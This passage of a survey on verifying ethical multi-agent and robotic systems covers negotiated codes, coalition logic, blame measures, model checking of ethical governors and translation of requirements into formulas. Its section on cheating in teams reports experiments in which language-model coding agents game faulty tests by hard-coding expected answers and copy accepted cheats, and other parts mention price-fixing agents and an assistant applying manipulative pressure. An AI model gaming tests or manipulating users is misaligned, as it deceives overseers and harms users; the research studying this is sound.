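All these judges start with rules that people wrote. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier (2019) instead propose that agents negotiate a code of conduct made up of permissions, obligations and prohibitions. The agents would play a tournament of different games, such as 100 rounds of one game followed by 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Each agent would be able to simulate the consequences of its actions and recognise other players from one game to the next. Agents could also propose rules of behaviour for the others to accept or reject, and rules that survived repeated games would be added to the code.

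The argument for this is that players can sustain cooperation on their own if they expect to meet again and can punish those who break an agreement. The approach would also let different groups develop different codes, as human societies have. Nallur and Collier describe a design but report no results.

The main objection to a negotiated code is that it serves the agents that negotiate it. Two pricing agents that meet every day could agree to keep prices high and punish any discount. The agreement would be profitable for both and stable under repeated play, but the customers who pay the high prices have no say in it. Nallur and Collier also expect the outcome to depend on each agent's negotiating strength, so the code may be unfair even to the participants. A negotiated code still needs to be checked against rules that protect outsiders.

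### Harm without a rule-breaker

Nallur and Collier warn that agents can each behave acceptably and still fail as a group, like the two care robots that each left the emergency call to the other. Suppose six care robots recharge from a circuit that can supply 10 kilowatts and also powers a patient's oxygen machine. Each robot follows a rule to draw no more than 2 kilowatts. If all six charge at that limit at once, they draw 12 kilowatts, the breaker trips, and the oxygen machine stops.

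A checker that examines the robots one at a time finds no violation, and each robot keeps a perfect trust score. Lowering each robot's limit to 1.6 kilowatts would make six robots safe, at 9.6 kilowatts in total, but a seventh would bring the total to 11.2. A limit of 10 kilowatts on the total would work for any number of robots. However, a robot can't determine from its own consumption whether the group is within that limit, so it would have to measure what the others draw or request permission from a shared controller.

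### What a coalition can force

Strategic logics describe what agents can achieve together. In alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in full in 2002, a coalition is any set of agents. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ means that coalition C has a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. The requirement that no coalition can force an overload is then:

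¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩ ◇overload, for every coalition C

The six robots fail this test because all six together form a coalition. The requirement is as strong as a ban on any run that contains an overload, because a larger coalition can do whatever a smaller one can, and all the agents together can produce any run in the model.

A designer who worries about a few faulty or hostile agents can use a weaker requirement, that no coalition of at most *k* agents can force the harm. The six robots satisfy it for *k* = 5, since five robots draw only 10 kilowatts. The checker has to test only coalitions with exactly *k* members, because a coalition can force anything that a smaller coalition within it can. For 20 robots and *k* = 5, there are still 15,504 coalitions to test.

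The weaker requirement doesn't rule out accidents. No five robots can force an overload, but all six can still cause one by plugging in for their own reasons. To address accidents, a designer can ask who can prevent the harm. The formula ⟨⟨{r}⟩⟩ □¬overload means that robot r alone can keep the circuit safe forever. It is true of each of the six robots, because the other five can't overload the circuit if r never plugs in. With seven robots, it takes two to guarantee safety.

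The cost of checking such formulas depends on what the agents can observe and remember.

| What the agents can use | Cost of checking a formula |
|---|---|
| The complete current state | Time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula |
| Only what they observe now | Δ₂ᵖ-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Everything they have observed so far, but never the complete state | Undecidable: no program can answer every such question |

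The first computational requirement is larger than it looks, because joint states and joint choices both multiply with each added agent. If six robots each choose between charging and idling at every step, the model has 4,096 transitions. With twenty robots, it has about a trillion.

Checking is harder when agents have imperfect information, because an agent must act the same way in all situations that look the same to it. Suppose one of two codes opens a medicine cabinet, and a wrong code locks it for good. Each possible state of the lock has a code that opens it, but neither code works in both states, so a robot that doesn't know the right code can't guarantee that it will open the cabinet. The checker therefore can't examine each state separately and has to search for one strategy that works in all the states the robot can't tell apart.

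For simple formulas like those above, a check that assumes perfect information is often enough to rule out deliberate harm, and it takes less computation than one that models what each agent can see. If a coalition that sees everything can't force an overload, one that sees less can't either. But the perfect-information check can't confirm that agents are able to prevent harm. It may find that two robots can keep the circuit safe, although in practice neither can see when it needs to unplug. A designer who relies on agents to prevent harm therefore needs the check that models what each agent can see.

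### How cheating spreads in a team

The robots overloaded the circuit without influencing one another. Agents that run on language models may also change their behaviour when they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work in a given round as one agent. About four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

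Each agent in the main experiments received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain why if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

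In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it. Merely describing how the checker worked apparently weakened an explicit rule.

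The effect varied between models. With an empty record, gpt-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases and gpt-5.6-terra in 17%. One accepted cheat in the record raised these rates to 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. For some models, then, a good result in a test without teammates is a poor guide to how they behave in a team.

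Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may simply learn a method that works from the record. Changing only the label on identical code changed the cheating rate considerably, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why agents also copied rejected cheats. Both probably contribute.

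To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each seeing the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, while the others cheated in 2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments because, apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not control which neighbours cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat.

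Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

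Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

The experiments used programming tasks with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates may not apply to care robots or trading agents. They still give strong evidence that testing agents singly is not enough. The record can change an agent's behaviour. Tests with an empty record miss this effect, and so do proofs about one agent's program if their model omits the record. The checker also needs testing as part of the group, because a mistaken "accepted" can lead other agents to break the rule.

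### Dividing the blame

*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) draws on a psychological model in which blame begins when someone detects a norm violation. The judge looks for an agent that caused it, then considers whether the agent acted intentionally and, if so, why. Selfish reasons increase the blame, while self-defence or a greater good reduces it.

Applied to each robot's own rule, this process never starts, because no robot drew more than 2 kilowatts. If the norm is a limit on the total, there is a violation, but the judge then has to divide the causation. Common measures give different answers:

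| Measure | Six robots charging | Seven robots charging |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causation | Every robot is a cause | No robot is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Equal shares | 1/6 each | 1/7 each |

With six robots, the overload disappears if any one of them stays idle. If there are seven and one stays idle, the other six still trip the breaker, so no robot is responsible under the but-for test, even though the overload is worse. Chaput's learning agents can run into this problem because one of his methods rewards an agent for its own contribution by comparing the actual situation with one in which that agent had not acted. If seven robots learned only from a penalty for tripping the breaker, each comparison would show no difference, and none of them would learn to wait.

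*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's own action makes the difference. With seven robots, one other has to stay idle first, so *n* is 1 and the degree is 1/2. Unlike shares, these degrees need not add up to 1. Equal shares do, but they ignore differences between agents, such as whether a robot had been told of the danger.

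Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs before it acted. If one of the six robots thought there was a 10% chance that the other five would all be charging, its degree of blame is 0.1. This definition accounts for ignorance, but as with Little John, someone still has to ask whether the robot ought to have known more.

Responsibility is harder to divide when agents influence each other. In one of Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Roughly 52 of every 96 cheats therefore depended on that example, but nothing identifies which ones. The agents that copied it had the rule in their own instructions, so the example doesn't clearly excuse them. Whoever let a faulty test decide what was accepted also contributed.

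Boissier and colleagues note that artificial agents are not legal persons, so legal liability falls on people and companies, for example under the law on defective products. A robot's degree of blame can help engineers decide which behaviour to change. For the stopped oxygen machine, the engineers would also have to look at whoever set a 2-kilowatt limit per robot and connected six chargers to a 10-kilowatt circuit.

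## Proving how an agent will behave before it is deployed

Engineers could have found the overloaded circuit before any robot plugged in, because a model of the six chargers contains a run in which the breaker trips. A complete model is harder to build for an agent that reasons about ethics, because nobody can list everything the people and objects around it might do. Researchers therefore often verify only the program that makes decisions, separately from the software that controls movement. They check its decisions for every combination of information it could receive.

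The checker runs the decision program until the program needs a fact, such as whether a person is close to danger, and supplies one of the possible answers. When that run ends or reaches a state already examined, the checker goes back to the last question and supplies a different answer, until none remain. This method can show that a robot chooses for the right reasons, given the information it has. As Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, it can't show that the robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

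### Two kinds of property

A checker cannot test whether an agent "always acts ethically", because people disagree about the right answer to many dilemmas. Dennis and Fisher divide the properties from their own work into two groups, which roughly match verification and validation. One group concerns the implementation and requires the agent to pick whichever available option its ethical theory ranks as least bad.

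The other group of properties concerns the rules. Someone chooses a scenario, decides what a good agent would do in it, and checks that this agent does it. The scenario can be as broad as the one for the smart home that refused to evacuate, where the property covered every fire, by day or night. The home failed it even though it applied its theory exactly as written. Passing a few scenarios doesn't show that the rules are sound in others, so a developer needs both kinds of property.

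### Two people and a hole

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verifies a version of an ethical governor that Winfield and others had built for small robots. In the original experiment, a robot headed for a target while other robots, standing in for people, moved towards a hole. The robot could save a "person" by getting in the way. It succeeded every time with one person, but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

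The rebuilt governor simulates each available action and scores the outcome for each party as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. It keeps the actions with the lowest total for humans, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest total for the robot, so the robot will bump into someone to prevent a fall.

The researchers first put this governor in a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its target, but it could not prove that nobody fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The researchers instead proved the narrower property that a human does not fall if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

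They also exported the model to a checker that computes probabilities. The first human never fell, while the second fell with probability 0.71875. This happened because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the closest safe square to its target, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. Nothing in the governor favoured the first human. Choosing randomly among equally good squares would have changed the result, so the probability applies to this grid and can't be used to predict what physical robots would do.

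Next, they removed the grid. The checker gave the governor four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human collision and a robot collision. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes per action, or 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In all of them, the governor chose an action that put a human in the hole only when the other three actions did too. It chose one that put the robot in the hole only when every alternative put the robot or a human in the hole or involved a human in a collision.

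The second result holds for any surroundings that these four outcomes can describe, but it also exposes a questionable rule that would have the governor sacrifice the robot to avoid lightly bumping a person. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that their language can't rank a very bad outcome for the robot as worse than a mildly bad one for a human. The governor also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves it with only harmful ones afterwards, but neither problem affects the proof.

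### Ranking tasks by Asimov's laws

Bremner and colleagues built a governor that can also propose actions. It simulates the tasks that the robot's ordinary controller suggests. If all of them leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three points on the person's path where the robot could intercept that person. The governor then compares the tasks by applying Asimov's laws in order. Two extra rules break ties. If the person is far from danger, the robot prefers a point where it can wait longer, and if the person is close to it, the robot prefers a shorter walk, because walking carries some risk of falling.

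The researchers tried the governor on two humanoid robots, one of which played the human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with one dangerous object and one safe one. Without an order, the governed robot avoided the dangerous object, even though that object was its goal. It went to the object when the human ordered it to. When the human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted the human before obeying the order.

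For the proof, the checker took the place of the simulation. For each pair of tasks and each law, it supplied one of three results: the first task is better, the second is better, or they tie. Suppose that the governor chooses task *t*₁ when *t*₂ is available. In words, the three properties are:

- *t*₂ is not safer for the human.
- If *t*₂ fulfils the order better, *t*₁ is safer for the human.
- If *t*₂ is safer for the robot, *t*₁ is safer for the human or fulfils the order better.

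### How the combinations multiply

With *n* tasks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three laws give three comparisons per pair, and each comparison has three possible results, so there are at most 3 to the power 3*n*(*n* − 1)/2 combinations to check.

| Tasks | Pairs | Comparisons | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 19,683 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 387,420,489 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | About 206 trillion |

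For two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each property took between 43 and 52 seconds to check on a desktop computer. The model had more than 27 states because the checker also varied the tie-breaking facts and stored the steps of the program's reasoning. For three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week.

They then ruled out inconsistent comparisons by requiring that if *t*₁ is better than *t*₂ under some law, and *t*₂ is better than *t*₃, then *t*₁ is also better than *t*₃. This left 19 of the 27 possible patterns for each law, or 6,859 of the 19,683 combinations across the laws. A similar requirement on the overall ranking removed more. With both requirements the check finished, but it covered 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours per property, more than 5,000 times as long as with one fewer task.

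The assumptions also affected what the checker could prove. Without them, it quickly found a case in which the governor never chose a task, because *t*₁ beat *t*₂, *t*₂ beat *t*₃ and *t*₃ beat *t*₁. Comparing distances can't produce such a cycle, and Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that their comparisons can't either. A designer who ranked tasks by people's separate judgments of each pair, for example, could not assume that cycles would never occur.

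Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three. In their own experiments, however, the governor also compared two tasks from the controller, making five in total. Checking five directly would be infeasible at this rate, but a short argument covers any number of tasks. The governor selects a task only if it beats every other task in a one-to-one comparison, and each comparison goes through the laws in order. No rejected task can therefore be better than the chosen one under the first law that distinguishes them. This argument applies to the governor's mathematical definition, so it does not rule out programming mistakes in the actual code, which the model check examines in translation.

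The comparisons between tasks could also be wrong. The checker supplies "*t*₁ is safer for the human" as a fact and never calculates a distance. The paper's formal definition of this comparison has its inequality signs reversed, so a task counts as safer if it brings the human within the danger threshold while the alternative keeps the human outside it. A robot with that error in its code could satisfy all three properties and still let people walk into danger. The paper's prose gives the correct definition, and the robot's successful interceptions suggest that the code was correct too. Those few trials tested the distance calculation, which the 1.7 million states did not include.

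### An aircraft without a good option

The governor ranks tasks all the time, but in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues reserve ethical reasoning for emergencies. Their prototype, ETHAN, controls an uncrewed aircraft whose ordinary plans they assume to be ethical and already verified against the rules of the air. If no ordinary plan applies, or the current one isn't working, a planner proposes new plans and labels each with the ethical concerns it may violate, and the agent chooses the least bad one.

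The general order is the same as in the emergency-landing test, with harm to people ranked worst, followed by harm to animals, the aircraft and property. The researchers write this order in symbols with property first and people last, joined by signs that look like "greater than". The sign means "less bad to violate", so putting property first does not mean that it matters most.

A proof can also miss errors in the numbers a program uses to rank violations. In one scenario, the agent's aircraft loses its brakes as it lines up for take-off. If it turns left it may hit runway lights, if it turns right it may hit a member of staff, and if it continues it may hit a crewed aircraft crossing ahead. In the paper's text, a higher number marks a worse violation, with 4 for hitting the crewed aircraft and 1 for damaging the agent's own, so the agent turns left. The code listing reverses the numbers,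 so under the text's rule the agent would continue towards the crewed aircraft. A proof that the agent always picks the plan whose violations are numbered as least serious would still succeed, but a check that it turns left in this scenario would fail and reveal the error.

The proofs concern another emergency, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and a right turn, which the rules of the air require, hasn't helped. The planner offers three plans:

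- Turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule.
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks a minimum-height rule and risks hitting objects on the ground and another aircraft.
- Return to base, which risks hitting another aircraft.

The agent turns left and, if that fails, returns to base. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so the plans could succeed or fail in any order. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties of the same form: if the chosen plan involves a certain violation, every untried plan involves one at least as serious. The checker examined 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property.

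These properties are weaker than "the agent always chooses the most ethical plan". Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base. Both plans risk hitting another aircraft, so all four properties still hold, even though the landing adds two violations that the return to base avoids. The researchers note that further, similar properties can establish that the agent takes the best option. Here, this would require comparing the plans' complete lists of violations as well as the worst violation on each.

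A fuller study, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), then proved that its agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the study's emergency landing case, the checker tried every combination of four sites. The table compares the violations in Dennis and Fisher's later account of the case with those in the prototype's version.

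| Landing site | Violations under the four principles | Violations in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Not among the options |
| Empty public road | Property | Critical infrastructure, low-flying rule |
| Field with power lines | Property | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, low-flying rule, own aircraft |
| Field with people | People | People, low-flying rule |

The four principles rank the road and the power lines equally. The checker could confirm that the aircraft prefers an empty field to the road, but it was impossible to prove that the aircraft prefers the road to the power lines. The prototype does prefer the road, because its longer list of concerns distinguishes the two. Whether a preference can be proved can depend on how finely someone has divided "damage to property".

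### Theorem proving for moral values

A governor applies ethics only when choosing between actions. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, object that this leaves out rules about an agent's general behaviour, such as how fast it drives. They write a moral rule as a condition that must hold in a given context, and use a theorem prover to show that the agent maintains it.

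Their example is a self-driving car with two moral rules. Prudence limits it to 30 km/h on ice, and respect for other drivers requires at least 80 km/h on a motorway. On an icy motorway, no speed satisfies both. An ethical rule then ranks the values, and the ranking may depend on the circumstances. The researchers suggest that prudence might normally come first, but that respect could take precedence on the way to a hospital emergency department. If prudence always comes first, one way to write the resulting properties is:

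- ice → speed ≤ 30
- motorway ∧ ¬ice → speed ≥ 80

A theorem prover can establish such a property by showing that it is true at the start and that no step of the agent's program can make it false. It doesn't have to try each speed, whereas a model checker would need a finite list of speeds. Bonnet and colleagues use a method called GDT4MAS, in which designers describe the environment and each type of agent with variables, conditions that must always hold, and a tree of goals, each with a plan for achieving it. A program then attempts the proofs automatically. They prefer this to model checking for multi-agent systems because the number of possible runs soon becomes unmanageable.

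A failed proof, however, is hard to interpret. In first-order logic, no program can recognise every formula that isn't provable. If the prover stops without proving that the car obeys the speed rule, the car may break the rule or the prover may have missed a proof. A model checker that finishes its search determines whether its model obeys the rule and, if not, produces a run that breaks it, which an engineer can study. Bonnet and colleagues chose their method partly to reduce the number of true statements that the prover fails to prove.

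The icy-road rule would also need a deadline for slowing down, like those in the SLEEC language, before any normal car could satisfy it. Without one, a car doing 110 km/h when ice appears violates the rule immediately, however hard it brakes. The order of values is an input, so with some orders a prover could certify a car that drives at 80 km/h on ice on the way to hospital.

### Removing forbidden actions first

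Ghosh and Smith use their labels of obligatory, permissible and forbidden to modify the model before they check it. A program replaces the transitions that involve forbidden actions with a loop that keeps the agent where it is. The remaining model contains only permitted behaviour, and the checker searches it for a way to reach the goal.

They apply this to an uncrewed aircraft that taxis around obstacles and takes off. Six queries each took about 41 to 116 milliseconds. As the number of obstacles rose from 3 to 40, the take-off query's time grew only from 60 to 74 milliseconds. These figures are far better than those for the Asimov governor, but the task is much easier because each new obstacle adds a short piece to a single aircraft's route and doesn't multiply the choices at every earlier point.

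Five of the six queries check only whether some path exists, such as one on which the aircraft eventually takes off. A positive answer means that the permitted actions are enough to reach the runway's end, but not that the aircraft will take that path. The loops also allow runs in which it stops at an obstacle forever. Because the program has already removed the forbidden actions, the check can't show whether the real controller would perform one. The method can find an acceptable plan or detect that the prohibitions make the task impossible, but the controller still needs its own verification.

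*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) derives an agent's obligations from a model of its choices with weights on the outcomes, so designers don't have to assign every label by hand. A checker then tests whether the agent has a particular obligation, which can reveal that a controller would meet the wrong one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to learned behaviour and adds an algorithm that modifies the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, when an obligation is missing.

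The 2020 method represents a group of agents by the product of their models, so the number of states multiplies again. Two agents with 1,192 states each, the size of the two-task governor, could have 1,420,864 joint states. The designer must also decide how to combine the agents' weights, which is an ethical choice if one agent's gain is another's loss. Checking what some agents could force on the others, as with the charging robots, requires further work.

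### How hard it is to judge a plan

All the checks so far take the consequences of an action as given. If the checker has to work out the consequences of a sequence of actions, the difficulty depends on the ethical theory. Lindner and colleagues determined that difficulty for six principles, for the task of deciding whether a single finished plan is permissible.

| Principle | What the checker must examine | Worst-case difficulty |
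|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Each action in the plan | Time proportional to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | The plan with any set of actions removed | coNP-complete |
| Do no harm as a means | The plan with any set of effects removed | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | The same, plus four easy conditions | coNP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Every outcome that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |
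| Asimov's first law | Every plan that might avoid one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

Deontology is easy to check here because someone has already labelled each action as good, neutral or bad. The checker uses only these labels, not the actions' consequences.

When the checker looks for harm used as a means, it must search through combinations of effects, because removing one effect at a time, or every occurrence of an effect at once, can miss that the effect matters. Suppose that a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. If the checker removes the light from only one of them, the object remains visible and neither light seems to matter, so it has to remove both. But if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while removing only one changes the result.

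The proof for the do-no-harm principle turns a 3SAT problem into a plan. Some of the plan's actions each make one variable true, and removing such an action leaves its variable false, so every choice of removals corresponds to an assignment of true and false. Later actions test the formula's clauses. If all are satisfied, the next action prevents a certain harm, but the plan's last action causes it anyway. Removing actions can therefore avoid the harm only if the formula has a solution, so a fast general method for judging plans would also solve 3SAT quickly. In the printed proof, the action that should prevent the harm causes it, apparently by mistake.

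For utilitarianism, Lindner and colleagues start from any planning problem and add two bonuses worth 1 point each. The agent can collect the first at any time, but the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that collects only the first bonus is permissible if no other plan scores higher, which is true exactly when the original problem has no solution. Approving even this one-step plan therefore requires determining whether the original problem can be solved.

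These classifications are based on such translations between problems and require no assumption about exactly how long 3SAT takes to solve. Nobody knows whether any coNP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, because P versus NP remains open.

A faster 3SAT algorithm wouldn't necessarily make these checks practical. For a plan with 20 steps and 30 yes-or-no facts, an obvious translation into 3SAT uses a variable for each fact at each step, or about 600 variables. Even if the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables, solving the translated problem may take longer than trying the roughly one million ways to shorten the plan.

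*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) uses results of this type to reach a much broader conclusion, that perfect moral machines are impossible. Its argument combines the difficulty of planning with that of causal inference, partly observable surroundings, strategic behaviour and learning. The conclusion is plausible if "perfect" means correct and fast in every possible case. But worst-case results are a poor guide to a care robot that chooses among a few short plans, for which an exhaustive check may take less than a second.

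A designer can also run the checks that need less computation first. Lindner and colleagues prove that any plan permissible under their version of Asimov's first law is also permissible under the do-no-harm principle. A plan that fails the do-no-harm test therefore fails the Asimov test too, so the checker can reject it without searching through all the alternatives.

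## Turning real situations into statements a checker can read

A proof that a governor picks the safest task takes "this task is safer for the human" as given. Another part of the system has to determine whether that statement is true in the world. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, represent this part as a labelling function L, which assigns to each state x of a robot the set L(x) of basic statements that are true in it. A run x₀, x₁, x₂, … becomes the sequence L(x₀), L(x₁), L(x₂), …, and whether a temporal formula is true depends only on that sequence.

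If L(x) = L(y), no rule can treat states x and y differently, however different they look to people. L can also label a state incorrectly. A position sensor keeps such errors rare for a statement like "the robot is in parking lot 2", but no sensor measures whether an action "violates autonomy".

Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that recommends a course of action to a user. It can use misleading emotional pressure, or it can present the facts, state a recommendation and leave the decision to the user. The pressure may violate both autonomy (priority 70) and non-manipulation (priority 60), while the plain recommendation violates neither, so their engine picks the plain recommendation. The engine needs no rule to separate good persuasion from bad, because the labels on the two actions already contain that distinction.

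Suppose the labeller fails to label the pressure. Then neither action violates anything, and the engine reports a tie. Drechsler and Plump allow a higher layer to settle ties by some non-ethical goal, and if that goal is to get users to follow advice, the assistant will apply the pressure. Suppose the labeller also wrongly labels the blunt sentence "I think you should sell the house" as an attempt to take over the decision. Then the engine ranks the manipulation above the blunt sentence. In both cases the engine applies its definitions correctly, and a proof about the engine would still hold.

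### Why moral labels resist definition

It is hard to define a label so precisely that nobody can misapply it, even when the label is an ordinary word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in the 1950s and 1960s, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general terms open texture. He thought it came from more than careless drafting, because the rule's writers could not foresee every case and had not yet decided how much peace in the park matters compared with a child's fun in a toy car.

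A programmer can make Vehicle(x) exact by defining it as anything with a motor of more than 250 watts. A checker could then decide the doubtful cases, but it might decide some of them wrongly, banning some electric wheelchairs and admitting a racing cyclist. Hart's critic Lon Fuller added the case of veterans who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by almost any definition, but the rule may not be meant to cover it.

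Moral terms such as "cruel" add a further difficulty because they describe an action and condemn it at once. Bernard Williams called such concepts thick. A programmer might define "cruel" neutrally as "knowingly causes suffering", but that includes a dentist's work. Adding "without benefit to the person" excludes the dentist but still includes a fair prison sentence. John McDowell argued that someone who didn't share the concern behind a word like "cruel" might be unable to predict which new cases competent speakers would apply it to. If so, no list of neutral predicates will match the word. Other philosophers, such as Simon Blackburn, think the description can be separated from the attitude. On their view, a neutral definition may exist, but someone would still have to find it.

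The definitions that accompany Drechsler and Plump's properties describe privacy as avoiding "unjustified disclosure of private information". A labeller who follows this wording must decide whether a disclosure is justified before the engine makes the comparison that was supposed to settle that question. In their emergency example, an agent reveals confidential information to prevent serious harm, and the engine counts a privacy violation that the harm outweighs. Under the written definition, the disclosure looks justified, so there is no violation to outweigh. The program code uses the plainer label "discloses private information", which is easier to apply. Both labellings lead to the same verdict here, but they would produce different records, and they could produce different verdicts if the alternative action broke a promise instead.

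Neutral labels are therefore better where they exist. For the persuasion case, an engineer could ask whether the assistant stated something false, left out a known risk or repeated a request after a refusal. These questions are easier to answer than "did it manipulate the user?", but they don't cover everything that might count as manipulation. A doctor who shows a smoker a frightening and accurate picture of a diseased lung does none of the three, and people disagree about whether that is manipulation.

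### When a feature changes sides

Even a correct label may not have the same moral significance in every case. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another. For example, the pleasure an action would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public execution makes things worse. Particularists conclude that morality does not depend on general principles.

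In the priority engine, violating a property always counts against an action, though something more important may outweigh it. Suppose a patient asks a hospital agent to tell her sister about her diagnosis. The code labels disclosure, but not silence, as a privacy violation. The patient wants her sister to know, so it is inaccurate to treat the disclosure as a wrong outweighed by something more important.

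Exception clauses can handle this reversal. The hospital could write that the agent must not pass on a diagnosis unless the patient asks it to, in which case it must. One general rule then forbids the act in one case and requires it in the other. The philosopher John Horty developed this reply with default logic, in which a reason can lose its force when another fact undercuts it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge likewise argued that morality can have principles even if the same feature counts for an act in one case and against it in another.

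A particularist can answer that the list of exceptions never ends. The patient may have asked while confused, or her sister may be the person who is abusing her. This is a strong objection to a rule meant to cover all of life, but it is weaker when the rule covers one ward, where most requests are of a few kinds. Each new exception also needs its own labels, and "confused" and "abusive" are at least as hard to apply as "private". A clause that makes the rule more accurate therefore gives the labeller more chances to make mistakes.

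### From sentences to formulas

Engineers increasingly use language models to translate written requirements into formal statements. A translation has valid syntax if the checker can parse it, and correct meaning if it is true of exactly the same runs as the intended formula. A translation can have valid syntax but a very different meaning from the one intended. For instance, the "until" version of the hospital's consent rule had valid syntax but required every patient to consent eventually.

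*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) was an early measurement of how often formally valid problems have the wrong meaning. It used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a problem file lists objects, a starting state and a goal. The method turned each problem into a graph with a node for every object and every fact, and added goal facts that were implied but unstated. It then checked whether the objects could be matched one-to-one so that the generated graph was identical to the reference. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

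Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call specification the bottleneck in verifying such agents, citing a range of 24.8% to 34.2% on this benchmark, but those figures come from older models. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on the same benchmark and let each one revise its draft up to twice, using error messages from a parser, a planner and a second language model acting as critic. The other recent results below come from Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, and Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*.

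| Study | What the models translated | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa and colleagues | About 60 *Planetarium* problems per run | GPT-5.5: 93–98%; Claude Opus 4.7: 100% |
| Balyo and Chrpa | Informal goals from video game testers | All six models above 92%; the best 96% |
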